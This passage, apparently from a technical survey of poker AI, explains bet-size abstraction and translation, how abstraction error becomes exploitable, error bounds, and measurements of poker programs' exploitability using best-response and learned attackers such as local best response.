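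Designers chose the bet sizes by hand until about 2011, when the first algorithms for adjusting them automatically appeared. If the abstraction leaves out one of the program's own bets, the program only misses some opportunities. Leaving out one of the opponent's bets is more serious, because the opponent can still make it and the program then has to interpret it.

### Translating a missing bet

Schnizlein, Bowling and Szafron's *Probabilistic State Translation in Extensive Games with Large Action Sets* describes the most popular method at the time, which was to treat a bet missing from the abstraction as the closest bet in it. If the abstraction has bets of half the pot and the full pot, a bet of 0.74 pots counts as half the pot and one of 0.76 as the full pot. An opponent with a strong hand can bet 0.74 pots and get called as often as if it had bet only half the pot.

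Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, showed that the translation methods then in use were highly exploitable, and proposed the pseudo-harmonic rule. Let x be the actual bet, A the closest smaller bet in the abstraction and B the closest larger one, all measured in pots. The program reads x as A with probability

f(x) = (B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x)),

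and otherwise as B. For A = 0.5, B = 1 and x = 0.75, this gives

(0.25 × 1.5) / (0.5 × 1.75) ≈ 0.43.

The program therefore treats the bet as half the pot 43% of the time and as the full pot 57% of the time.

The rule meets five requirements that Sandholm sets out. It maps a bet that is in the abstraction to itself, and the probability of choosing A falls as x moves towards B. Multiplying all the amounts by the same factor doesn't change the probability, which varies smoothly both with x and with A and B. A simple linear rule, which would map a bet halfway between A and B to each with equal probability, also meets these requirements but is highly exploitable.

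The advantage of the pseudo-harmonic rule is clearest in the last round, against an opponent who has either the best hand or a worthless one. A bluff of x pots wins one pot if the program folds and loses x pots if it calls. Bluffing breaks even when the program calls with probability 1/(1 + x), which is 2/3 for half the pot, 1/2 for the full pot and 4/7 for 0.75 pots. A program using the rule calls with probability

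3/7 × 2/3 + 4/7 × 1/2 = 4/7,

exactly the right amount. The same calculation works for any A, B and x.

The linear rule can be far off when the abstraction has a wide gap between bet sizes. Suppose the abstraction contains only a bet of one pot and an all-in bet of 20 pots, and the opponent bets 10.5 pots. The program should call 8.7% of the time, but the linear rule treats the bet as one pot half the time, so the program calls 27% of the time. An opponent who makes this bet only with the best hand wins an average of 2.9 pots from these calls, instead of 0.9.

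Sandholm reports that the pseudo-harmonic rule was less exploitable than earlier rules in three small games, including Leduc hold'em. It also performed well against programs from the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition, and most leading teams had adopted it by 2015.

### What the program misjudges

Even with a good translation rule, the program still acts on the wrong numbers. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* gives the example of a bet of 12,000 chips when the nearest bets in the abstraction are 10,000 and 15,000. Suppose the pot held 10,000 before the bet. Calling costs 12,000 for a chance to win a final pot of 34,000, so calling is profitable if the program wins more than 35.3% of the time, assuming no further betting.

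| The program reads the bet as | Pot after a call | Chance of winning needed to call |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 33.3% |
| 12,000 (correct) | 34,000 | 35.3% |
| 15,000 | 40,000 | 37.5% |

If the program treats the bet as 10,000, it calls with a hand that wins 34% of the time and loses 440 chips on average. If it treats the bet as 15,000, it folds a hand that wins 37% of the time and gives up an average profit of 580 chips.

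These errors can build up over several rounds. Suppose the pot starts at one unit, each player has 20 units left, and the opponent bets 0.75 times the pot in three successive rounds. If the program reads every bet as half the pot and calls, it records the pot as doubling each time to reach 8 units. The actual pot grows by a factor of 2.5 each time and reaches 15.6 units. Under the pseudo-harmonic rule, with a separate random choice in each round, the program reads all three bets as half the pot about 8% of the time.

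By then each player has 12.7 units left, less than the pot, but the program's record shows 16.5, about twice the recorded pot. The program could correct its record, but it would still look up a strategy for a situation in which going all-in is a much larger bet relative to the pot.

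## How abstraction error becomes something an opponent can exploit

Abstraction error is the loss in the full game that results from solving a smaller one, and it has four sources. Opponents can trigger some of these errors deliberately. For example, if a program misreads a bet of 0.75 pots, the opponent decides whether and when to make that bet. Other errors depend on the cards, which no opponent controls.

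| Source of error | Example in poker | Can the opponent trigger it at will? |
|---|---|---|
| Merged situations | The agent plays a pair of aces like any other hand in the top fifth | Only if the opponent's own moves decide which of the situations arises |
| An opponent modelled with the same limits | The agent bluffs as if its opponent could not tell two hands apart | Yes, by using any distinction or move that the model lacks |
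| Mistranslated moves | The agent treats a bet of 0.75 pots as half the pot | Yes, by choosing the bet |
| An imperfect or overfitted solution | The agent plays badly after bets that the solver rarely tried | Partly, because the opponent chooses its bets but not the cards |

Chance limits the damage from merged cards. Pairs of aces make up 6 of the 1,326 possible starting hands, and the opponent can't change how often they are dealt. An agent that loses a big blind every time it holds aces, but makes no other mistake, loses only about 4.5 mbb/g. This limit doesn't apply when the opponent's moves determine which of the merged situations arises.

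### A situation that the opponent can force

Suppose two situations look the same to an agent but need opposite actions, and the wrong action loses one point. One situation is common, and the other arises once in 1,000 training games. An agent that always plays for the common situation loses an average of 0.001 points per game in training. An opponent who can force the rare situation wins one point every game, which is 1,000 times the agent's average loss in training.

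The agent could hedge by playing for the rare situation with probability q. Its average loss in training is then 0.001 + 0.998q, and its worst-case loss is the larger of q and 1 − q.

| Probability of playing for the rare situation | Average loss in training | Loss to an opponent who forces the worse situation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.101 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The best guarantee is a loss of 0.5, and the agent then loses that much in ordinary games too. An agent that could tell the situations apart would lose nothing.

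The solver's choice depends on how the abstract game represents the rare situation. If it is a chance event with a probability of 0.001, always playing for the common situation is an exact equilibrium strategy, and further computation will not change it. If the abstract opponent can choose the situation, the solver will hedge equally between the two.

The rare situation is a blind spot, meaning one that the agent rarely met in training and handles badly, but that an opponent can bring about. Ordinary testing can easily miss it, since there is a 37% chance that it never comes up in 1,000 games against opponents like those in training. An attacker does not need full control, because raising the situation's frequency to 10% lowers the agent's average result by 0.1 per game.

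### Opponents without the modelled limits

An agent that sees everything it needs can still be exploitable, because its solver may have prepared it for an opponent who sees less than the real opponent does. Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, give a small zero-sum example. Chance picks one of four positions with equal probability. The agent sees the position and either ends the game or passes the move to the opponent. The opponent then chooses left or right, winning 1 if the choice is correct and losing 1 otherwise. The example works for any small payoff for ending the game, and we use 0.02 here.

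| Position | Result for the agent if it ends the game | Opponent's correct choice if the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.02 | Right |
| 2 | −0.02 | Left |
| 3 | −0.02 | Right |
| 4 | +0.02 | Left |

In the full game, the opponent can tell positions 1 and 2 from positions 3 and 4. In the abstraction, the opponent cannot tell any of the four apart. The agent ends the game in positions 1 and 4, gaining 0.02, and passes in positions 2 and 3. After a pass, the abstract opponent can only guess, and the agent wins 0.01 per game on average.

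The real opponent does much better. If it gets the move in the first pair of positions, it knows the position is 2 and chooses left. If it gets the move in the second pair, it knows the position is 3 and chooses right. It wins 1 in half of all games and averages 0.49 per game. The agent could have guaranteed itself an average of 0 by always ending the game.

### When a finer abstraction gives a worse strategy

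Refining an abstraction can make the resulting strategy more exploitable. Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) found such cases, which they call abstraction pathologies, in Leduc hold'em, a game small enough to solve exactly. Their paper, *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested the assumption that a larger abstraction leaves less to exploit because it resembles the full game more closely. The results of the Annual Computer Poker Competition had appeared to support this assumption, since the team that solved the largest abstract game won in most years.

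Waugh and colleagues used card abstractions that hide some of the differences between jacks, queens and kings, and reduce the shared card to whether it pairs the player's own card. They applied these abstractions to the agent, to the opponent it was prepared for, or to both. They then solved each abstract game and calculated how much an unrestricted opponent could win from the agent's strategy. The table gives exploitability in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who gives up the one-chip ante in every hand loses 500 of these units per hand.

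| Private cards that a limited player can tell apart | Only the agent is limited | Only the modelled opponent is limited | Both are limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen and king | 55.2 | 491.0 | 359.9 |
| King from the other two | 69.0 | 348.9 | 272.2 |
| Jack from the other two | 126.3 | 345.7 | 440.6 |
| None | 219.3 | 459.5 | 755.8 |

When both players are limited, letting them tell a jack from a queen raises exploitability from 272.2 to 359.9. The table also distinguishes the effect of the agent's own limits from the effect of underestimating the opponent. An agent that could not see its private card until the shared card arrived, but was prepared for an unrestricted opponent, had an exploitability of 219.3. Agents that had no limits themselves but were prepared for a limited opponent were all more exploitable, at 345.7 or more.

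The difference was even larger for bets. In a no-limit version of the game with 12 bet sizes, an agent that could only go all-in but was prepared for all 12 of its opponent's bets was exploitable for 5.7 thousandths of a chip per hand. An agent that could make all 12 bets but expected its opponent only to go all-in was exploitable for 247.7 thousandths. An agent that could only go all-in and expected the same of its opponent was exploitable for 238.0. Adding a pot-sized bet for both players raised this to 373.3, and then adding bets of half the pot and twice the pot lowered it to 94.0.

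### Why refinement can hurt

Giving the agent more options can let it exploit limits that only the modelled opponent has. *Lossy Stochastic Game Abstraction with Bounds* (Sandholm and Singh, 2012) describes a defender who can guard location A, guard location B or stand between them. The defender earns 2 for guarding the location that the attacker chooses, 0 for guarding the other one and 1 for standing between them. Suppose the abstraction allows the attacker to attack only A. If it allows the defender only to guard B or stand between the locations, the defender stands between them, which is optimal in the full game. If it also allows the defender to guard A, the defender always does so, and a real attacker wins every time by attacking B.

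Giving the modelled opponent more options can also backfire. Waugh and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the agent chooses A or B and the opponent chooses a, b, c or d. The numbers are the agent's payoffs.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

In the full game, the agent should play B with probability 8/9, which guarantees 5.33. The next table shows the results when the solver works with fewer actions.

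| Agent's actions | Opponent's actions | Solver's probability of B | Expected payoff in the smaller game | Guaranteed payoff in the full game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | a, b | Anything from 5/8 to 1 | 7 | 3.75 to 5.33 |
| A, B | a, b, c | 6/11 | 6.36 | 3.27 |
| B | c | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| A, B | c | 0 | 8 | 0 |

When the abstraction includes only the opponent's actions a and b, the optimal strategy of the full game is among its solutions. Adding c makes B less attractive, so the solver shifts towards A. But the abstraction still lacks d, the action that does the most damage against A, so the agent ends up with a worse guarantee than under any solution of the coarser game.

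The last row also shows how overfitting works. If a solver starts by playing A and B equally often, the agent is guaranteed at least 3 in the full game. As the solver approaches the exact solution to the smaller game, that guarantee falls to 0 and the agent's exploitability in the full game grows from 2.33 to 5.33.

An abstract game can have several equilibria, and solvers usually do not check which is safest in the full game. In one of the Leduc tests, the solver's strategy was exploitable for 345.7, while another equilibrium of the same abstract game was exploitable for 232.9. Even with the safest equilibrium, a finer game can produce a more exploitable strategy than a coarser one. The safest equilibrium of the finer game in which both players could tell all three cards apart was exploitable for 357.7, far above the 272.2 of the coarser game. Finding the safest equilibrium also takes as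 much work as solving a game with an unrestricted opponent.

### When refinement does help

Waugh and colleagues proved that refining the agent's own abstraction never increases exploitability if the modelled opponent is unrestricted. The solver then maximises the agent's true worst-case payoff over the strategies that the abstraction allows. If the set X′ contains every strategy in X and possibly more, then

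max over x in X′ of min over y of u(x, y) ≥ max over x in X of min over y of u(x, y),

where y ranges over all the opponent's strategies in the full game. With a restricted opponent, the minimum covers too few replies, so a strategy that looks better may have a worse true minimum.

Bard and colleagues found the same pattern in limit hold'em. Their agent used 5, 8 or 12 buckets per division, and the modelled opponent used 5, 8 or 12 buckets or no abstraction. The table gives exploitability in milli-big-blinds per game (mbb/g).

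| Agent's buckets | Opponent: 5 | Opponent: 8 | Opponent: 12 | Opponent: no abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 317 | 283 | 234 | 122 |
| 8 | 380 | 313 | 256 | 101 |
| 12 | 436 | 379 | 289 | 87 |

Exploitability falls along every row as the modelled opponent becomes more capable. Down the columns, giving the agent more buckets raises exploitability when the modelled opponent is restricted and lowers it only in the last column. Increasing both players' buckets together also lowered exploitability here, from 317 to 313 to 289, although no theorem guarantees this.

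Preparing an agent for the strongest opponent weakens its ordinary play. The least exploitable agent, at 87 mbb/g, lost 22 mbb/g in direct matches against the most exploitable one, at 436 mbb/g. A designer who judged the agents only by their match results would have chosen the one with the worst guarantee.

### Bounds that add up errors over the game

Pathologies show that more detail is not always safer, but guarantees are still possible. If the abstract game is close enough to the full game in every relevant respect, its equilibria must be nearly safe. Sandholm and Singh proved a bound of this kind for Markov (stochastic) games, in which every player sees the current state.

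Abstraction error includes reward error and transition error. Reward error is the largest difference between a payoff in the full game and its counterpart in the abstract game. Transition error takes the largest difference in the probability of moving to each next abstract state, then sums these differences. Both cover every state and every combination of actions, so a rare state counts as much as a common one. In the example of the forced situation, the agent must act the same way in both situations, so any payoff assigned to the merged situation is wrong by at least 0.5 in one of them.

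Let r be the reward error, t the transition error and W_j the highest value any player can have in the abstract game with j steps left. Over a game of k steps, a player's values in the two games differ by at most

f = k·r + t·(W₁ + … + W_(k−1)).

An error in a payoff causes a loss once, while an error in a transition puts the player in the wrong state for the rest of the game, so the loss depends on all the payoffs still available. In the full game, no player can gain more than 2k·f by deviating from an equilibrium of the abstract game.

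Suppose each step pays between 0 and 1, so that W_j is at most j, and both errors are only 0.001.

| Steps | Highest possible total payoff | Bound on the gain from deviating |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 8.4 |
| 40 | 40 | 65.6 |

Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by about eight. By 40 steps, the bound exceeds the highest possible payoff, so it guarantees nothing. Sandholm and Singh expected actual losses to be far smaller than the bound in most games.

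### Bounds for games with hidden information

*Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) derives a bound for games with hidden information in which the abstract players may forget what they once knew. For each pair of merged information sets, the paper matches every ending that can follow one set with an ending that can follow the other. It then measures differences in the payoffs of matched endings, in the probabilities of later chance events, and in how likely the player is to be at each position within the information set.

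The bound weights these errors by how likely chance and the other players are to bring them about, then adds them up over the player's successive decisions. If the only errors are in the payoffs, and each payoff is off by 0.01, a player with four decisions per game can gain at most 4 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.08 by deviating. An earlier bound grew with the number of information sets in the whole game. A pair of aces and a pair of kings lead to different winners against at least one opposing hand, so a measure based on the largest difference puts them as far apart as aces and twos. Weighting by probability captures their similarity better, putting them much closer together.

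The bound requires matched endings to follow the same sequence of actions by the other players. This prevents opponents from influencing which of the merged situations the agent is in, so it excludes cases like the forced situation. The assumption is hard to drop because an error measure based only on payoffs and chance probabilities can miss what an opponent can exploit. In the game with four positions, the abstraction changes neither, so that measure would be zero, yet the agent's strategy loses 0.49 per game to a real opponent.

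Kroer and Sandholm tested the bound in die-roll poker, where players bet on the sum of two private dice. They merged the 36 information sets at the last level of the game into fewer sets. When one or two sets remained, the bound exceeded the largest payoff in the game. With eight, it was smaller than the loss from always folding, and with eleven it was zero.

They also ran CFR on versions with four-sided dice in which the players' rolls were correlated. When the correlation was strong enough, the two players' combined regret in the full game stopped falling after about 1,000 iterations. In the most strongly correlated version it levelled off at about 0.25, compared with 1 for always folding. More iterations would reduce the solver's error but not the remaining regret, which probably comes from the merged information. The theoretical bound was of the same order of magnitude.

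### Finding the best abstraction is hard

A designer would ideally find the smallest abstraction that keeps the error within a given limit. Sandholm and Singh proved that this problem is NP-complete even in a game with two players, one state and one step. In their proof, an attacker picks a location and each of the defender's actions guards a certain set of locations. To stay within the error limit, an abstraction must keep enough of the defender's actions to cover every location. Deciding whether k actions are enough is the set cover problem, which is NP-complete. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm is guaranteed to come within a constant factor of the smallest number of actions.

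Choosing which information sets to merge is also hard. Kroer and Sandholm proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether an abstraction of a given size meets their bound, even with a single player and a game tree of height two. The proof turns points in a plane into information sets, so finding the best abstraction means finding the best clusters. The link to clustering also gives designers a fast algorithm for some games. When payoffs are on the same scale, it can find a single-level abstraction whose error bound is at most twice the smallest possible. This guarantee does not extend to several levels, because merging at one level affects which merges are possible at others.

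These are worst-case results. Sandholm and Singh note that integer programs for a related poker problem ran in less than a second.

### Why the bounds are hard to use in full-size poker

The best practical poker abstractions do not satisfy the assumptions behind the earlier bounds, as Kroer and Sandholm acknowledge in *A Unified Framework*. Čermák and colleagues similarly argue that these restrictions keep designers from making abstract games small enough to be useful. Their own algorithms, which restore forgotten information where needed, avoid the restrictions but still have to work with the original game.

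*A Unified Framework* replaces the restrictive assumptions with an exact account of the loss. It splits what a player could gain by deviating in the full game into three parts:

- what the player could already gain in the abstract game because the solver stopped early,
- how differently the abstract game misjudges the payoffs and probabilities of the chosen strategy and of the best deviation from it,
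- what the player loses because merged information sets prevent it from acting differently in each.

The last two parts are exact for any given strategy, and only the solver's error is an upper bound. The formula also covers imperfect-recall abstractions and approximate equilibria, which poker programs use in practice. But it includes the player's best response in the full game. Anyone who can compute that best response can calculate exploitability directly, so the formula can explain a loss afterwards but cannot predict it.

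Researchers have continued to work on bounds for games in which players see the state. *Approximate State Abstraction for Markov Games* (2024) bounds how far the equilibria of an abstract game can be from those of the original and tests the method on a simple version of soccer. In no-limit hold'em, even measuring the errors is infeasible, because finding the largest or average difference between the full game and its abstraction would require searching the full game, which is far too large.

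## How exploitable poker programs proved to be when measured

Researchers cannot easily predict how much abstraction will weaken a strategy for full-size poker, but they can measure the effect afterwards by computing or approximating a best response to the finished strategy. Exact measurements became possible in 2011 for limit hold'em, which has fixed bet sizes. In no-limit hold'em, researchers can only attack a program and see how much they win. For both games, they usually compare the results with a player who folds every hand, who is exploitable for 750 mbb/g. Professionals aim to win about 50 mbb/g.

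### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

The standard calculation visits every state of the game once, which for limit hold'em would take about ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced this to about a day with four changes:

1. The standard method looks up the program's strategy again for each hand the attacker might hold. But the program can't see the attacker's cards, so its probabilities are the same every time. The new method goes through the public states (the shared cards and the betting so far) and handles all the attacker's hands together. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.
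2. When the players show their cards, the standard method compares each of the attacker's possible hands with each of the program's. The new method sorts the hands by strength and keeps running totals of how likely the program is to hold a weaker or stronger one. It then corrects for pairs of hands that would use the same card twice. This step was 7.7 times faster.
3. Merging equivalent suits made the tree of public states 21.5 times smaller.
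4. The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent parts of about 4.5 minutes each, which 72 processors can finish in just over a day.

The result is still exact as long as the program treats equivalent suits the same way. Johanson and colleagues used the method on programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with the cooperation of the programs' developers. The table also gives each program's result against Rockhopper, the top-ranked entrant.

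| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/g) | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

All seven programs were less exploitable than a player who folds every hand, but even the least exploitable could lose more than 2.5 times what a professional aims to win. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent was unlikely to win that much without knowing the program's complete strategy in advance.

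The match results barely reflect these differences. Four programs lost less than 10 mbb/g to Rockhopper, yet their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399. Rockhopper itself was more than twice as exploitable as Hyperborean.IRO. PULPO, the second most exploitable program in the table, won a separate event scored on total winnings against all entrants. It used no randomness, which made it more exploitable but helped it win more from weak opponents.

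The same method showed how abstraction affects exploitability in limit hold'em, a full-size game. Larger abstractions gave less exploitable strategies with all four abstraction methods that Johanson and colleagues tried, whereas in Leduc hold'em, refining an abstraction sometimes produced a worse strategy. But running the solver for longer on the same abstraction reduced exploitability in the full game quickly at first and then slowly increased it, even as the strategy kept improving in the abstract game.

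Solving a game with slightly wrong payoffs could produce a less exploitable strategy. One strategy used by the program Polaris came from a solver that counted every win as worth 7% more than its true value. This strategy was exploitable for 227 mbb/g, compared with 235 for a strategy from the same abstraction with the true payoffs. Johanson and colleagues suggest that the change may have masked some of the errors caused by abstraction.

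### Cepheus

In January 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta and the programmer Oskari Tammelin announced Cepheus, a program that plays limit hold'em almost perfectly. They had solved the full game, simplifying it only by treating equivalent suits as the same. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the original paper, describes the computation.

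They used CFR+, a variant of CFR that never lets an action's running total fall below zero, so it returns to an action as soon as that action becomes useful. In the earlier CFR example with folding, calling and raising, folding ended the first iteration with a total of −0.2. It did better in the second, but that only brought its total back to 0, so the player still never folded in the third. With CFR+, folding would have started the second iteration at 0 and ended it at 0.2, and the player would have folded a quarter of the time in the third.

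Even with equivalent suits merged, the game has 1.4 × 10^13 information sets, and the tables for ordinary CFR would have taken 262 terabytes. Bowling and colleagues compressed the stored values about 13-fold. They also used the current strategy instead of the average strategy that CFR normally outputs, because the current one turned out to be less exploitable. Together these changes reduced the storage to 10.9 terabytes, spread over the disks of 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. The computation made 1,579 passes through the whole game in 68.5 days, using 900 core-years.

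An exact best-response calculation put the exploitability of Cepheus at 0.986 mbb/g. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved because a human lifetime of play would not reliably reveal a weakness this small. Someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. Over that many hands, a perfect attacker would expect to win about 60,000 big blinds from Cepheus, but with a standard deviation of about 39,000, the attacker would still have about a 6% chance of finishing behind.

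Researchers could also use Cepheus as a nearly perfect opponent for testing older programs. Most of the programs in the next table are the University of Alberta's competition entries, called Hyperborean.

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/g) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298 | 27.4 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 267 | 22.5 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 441 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135 | 10.8 |
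| Hyperborean 2011 | 106 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37 | 9.2 |
| Cepheus | 0.986 | 0 |

The losses to Cepheus have margins of error of 2.4 to 2.9 mbb/g, even though each pair of programs played a million deals from both sides. A match of 100,000 ordinary hands would have had a margin of 31 mbb/g, too wide to show that Cepheus was better than any program in the table.

Hyperborean 2009 was the most exploitable of these programs, but it did better against Cepheus than its predecessors did. Its designers solved its abstraction in separate fragments, which allowed much finer detail and improved its results in matches but came with no guarantee about exploitability.

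Hyperborean 2011 was solved against an opponent limited to the same abstraction. CFR-BR used that abstraction too, but its solver looked for the strategy within it that was least exploitable in the full game. Exploitability fell from 106 to 37 mbb/g, so about two thirds of Hyperborean 2011's weakness came from how the abstraction was solved rather than from merging its own hands. The matches against Cepheus did not show this improvement.

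### Local best response in no-limit hold'em

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a simple attacker for no-limit hold'em called local best response (LBR). It has access to the program's strategy but not to the cards the program holds, and it plays each hand as follows:

1. At the start, it treats every pair of private cards that the program could hold as equally likely.
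2. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies the probability of each pair by how often the program would take that action with those cards. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
3. On its own turn, it calculates what each option would earn if nobody bet again afterwards. For a bet, it uses the program's strategy to work out how often the program would fold and which hands it would keep.
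4. It chooses the option with the highest expected payoff, or folds if no option is worth more than zero.

When there is no bet to match, a bet of a chips into a pot of P chips is worth

f · P + (1 − f) · (w · (P + a) − (1 − w) · a),

where f is the probability that the program folds and w is LBR's chance of beating the hands that the program keeps. Suppose the pot is 10 big blinds and LBR would win 40% of the time if both players checked (declined to bet). Checking is then worth 4 big blinds. If a bet of 10 makes the program fold 60% of its hands and LBR beats the rest 25% of the time, the bet is worth 6 + 0.4 × (5 − 7.5) = 5 big blinds, so LBR bets.

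LBR follows the rules of the game, so on average it cannot win more than a true best response would. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error.

The bound can be far too low, because LBR looks only one action ahead. Against a program that always calls, in a game where each player has 200 big blinds, the best response is to wait for the last card and go all-in with any hand that is more likely to win than lose. A player doing this goes all-in on half of all hands and wins three quarters of those, for an average gain of 50 big blinds per hand played. LBR goes all-in as soon as it is ahead and sometimes loses to later cards, so it averages only 34. When Lisý and Bowling made it check or call in the first two rounds, it averaged 49.

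They then tested two older versions of Hyperborean, along with Slumbot and Act1, which had come second and third in the 2016 competition. They also tested a fifth program that distinguished every hand but was limited to folding, calling, betting the pot and going all-in. The table gives LBR's winnings in mbb/g, with losses shown as negative numbers.

| Program | LBR can only fold or call | LBR has 56 bet sizes in every round | Highest result with any settings |
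|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 574 | 4,789 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 763 | 4,020 |
| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,429 | 3,302 |
| All hands distinguished, few bets | −424 | 1,607 | 2,403 |

All five programs could lose more than a player who always folds, and the four competition programs could lose more than four times as much as that player. This weakness was not visible in their match results. In the 2016 competition, for example, Slumbot lost to the winner by only 12 mbb/g.

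These losses are also far larger than those in limit hold'em, partly because players can bet much more when bet sizes aren't fixed. A player who always calls is exploitable for 1,163 mbb/g in limit hold'em and about 50,000 mbb/g in the no-limit game.

Lisý and Bowling attribute more of the losses to merged hands than to missing bet sizes. LBR won 4,743 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2013 using only bets in the program's abstraction, so the program had nothing to translate. Allowing other bets raised this only to 5,062, and added nothing against Hyperborean 2014. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* instead attributes the losses to bet translation, which did cause large losses for the fifth program. LBR lost 536 mbb/g to that program when limited to the program's own bet sizes, but won 2,403 with 56 sizes. LBR still won about 1,980 when the program translated bets randomly to neighbouring sizes.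 Either kind of abstraction was therefore enough to make a program more exploitable than one that always folds.

### What a failed attack shows

LBR failed to exploit DeepStack, a program that computes its strategy during play instead of looking it up in a solved abstraction. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that LBR lost more than 350 mbb/g to the program under a variety of settings. They conclude that DeepStack either is much less exploitable than earlier programs or has weaknesses that only a deeper search could find.

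LBR's record shows why the second possibility is serious. The fifth program in Lisý and Bowling's tests was small enough to calculate exactly how much a best response would have won if both players used only the program's four actions. The answer was 90 mbb/g, but LBR lost 536. LBR's failure against DeepStack therefore puts no upper limit on DeepStack's exploitability, and shows only that the attack that won so much from the older programs no longer worked.

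An attack's result also depends on its settings. Timbers and colleagues cite an experiment in which LBR's result against a single strategy ranged from −867 to 46 mbb/g depending on which bets it could use. Allowing more bets does not always help LBR, because it may choose one that looks good one step ahead and miss a better opportunity later. Testers therefore try many settings and report the highest result, which is still only a lower bound on the strategy's exploitability.

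### Attackers that learn

LBR relies on a rule of thumb designed for poker, namely that nobody will bet again. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that learns how valuable each position is to the attacker. Their method, ISMCTS-BR (2022), trains a new attacker for every program it tests. Before each move, it runs many simulations of the rest of the game:

1. It calculates how likely each of the program's hidden hands is, as LBR does, and draws one at random.
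2. It plays the game forward from there. The program's moves come from its actual strategy, while the attacker favours moves that the network recommends or that did well in earlier simulations.
3. When it reaches a position it hasn't simulated before, the network estimates the final result, and the method updates its averages for the moves that led there.
4. After the last simulation, the attacker chooses its move based on how often it tried each one.

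The network then learns from the finished games to predict their results and the moves that the search preferred. If the program's strategy is too slow to query, or the tester can see only its moves, a second network can learn to imitate the program. This makes the attack weaker, but the attack's average winnings against the real program are still a valid lower bound on how exploitable the program is.

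In limit hold'em, ISMCTS-BR won 90% of what a best response would win from a player who acts at random, while LBR won 65%. Against a reconstruction of the 2016 version of Slumbot, ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 mbb/g using the four basic actions. This was more than LBR won when it could bet in every round, but less than a third of the 4,020 mbb/g LBR won when it waited until the third round to bet. LBR, a simple attacker with one well-chosen restriction, therefore found a much larger weakness than ISMCTS-BR, a learned attacker that used about 130 specialised AI chips.

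A learned attacker can also fail because it never wins a game by chance and so has no successes to learn from. In an early draft from 2020, Timbers and colleagues attacked a chess program at several stages of its training. The attacker beat the version from 50,000 training steps but not those from 100,000 steps or later. They think it failed against the later versions for this reason. The program was still beatable, since it could not defeat the standard chess engine Stockfish above level 5.

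Attackers can win far more often if they first train against weaker versions of their target. In Go, attackers trained directly against two programs at full strength won about 20% and 40% of their games. When Timbers and colleagues began with versions that searched less and gradually increased the search, the win rate rose to about 90%. The earlier attacks had therefore understated how exploitable the programs were.

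In Leduc hold'em, a player who always folds has an exploitability of 1, and a strategy from seven iterations of CFR+ has almost the same exploitability, 1.01, but the attacker needed more training to exploit the CFR+ strategy. Training time measures difficulty for only one kind of attacker, though, and another might find the weakness sooner. Calculating exploitability exactly, where possible, is also much faster than training an attacker. In the 2020 draft, the exact calculation took 30 microseconds in Leduc, while the learned attack took 150 seconds.

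### Newer evaluations

*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied these tests to a new kind of program by training attackers against Solly, which plays the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In the three-player game, the attackers earned about 1 unit per round against a barely trained Solly and about 0.25 against later versions. Solly had clearly become harder for these attackers to exploit. But 0.25 is again only a minimum for what an attacker could win, and part of the fall could reflect weaknesses that these attackers failed to find.

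*AlphaExploitem* (2026) studies programs that try to profit from weak opponents, and notes that exploitability can be computed exactly in Leduc poker and the even smaller Kuhn poker. Computing it is intractable in full no-limit hold'em. In *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) tested a new program for that game against the latest version of Slumbot. The program learns its own bet sizes instead of choosing from a fixed list. It played about evenly with Slumbot, which is a strong result for a program trained on a single graphics processor, but an even match does not limit how much a best response could win from it.

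## Re-solving parts of the game during play

The poker programs that lost thousands of mbb/g to local best response had fixed their strategy in advance, using one coarse abstraction for the entire game. Subgame solving instead computes a finer strategy for the rest of the hand once a particular situation arises. By the third betting round, the bets and shared cards have ruled out so much of the game that a program can solve what remains without merging any hands.

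In chess or Go, the best continuation depends only on the current position and the moves that can follow it, so a program can ignore the rest of the game. Researchers solved checkers by splitting it into independent parts. Hidden information prevents a program from treating parts of a game separately like this. A poker player has to judge which cards the opponent is likely to hold, which depends on how the opponent would have played each hand earlier. That depends on what the opponent could have won elsewhere in the game.

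### How naive solving goes wrong

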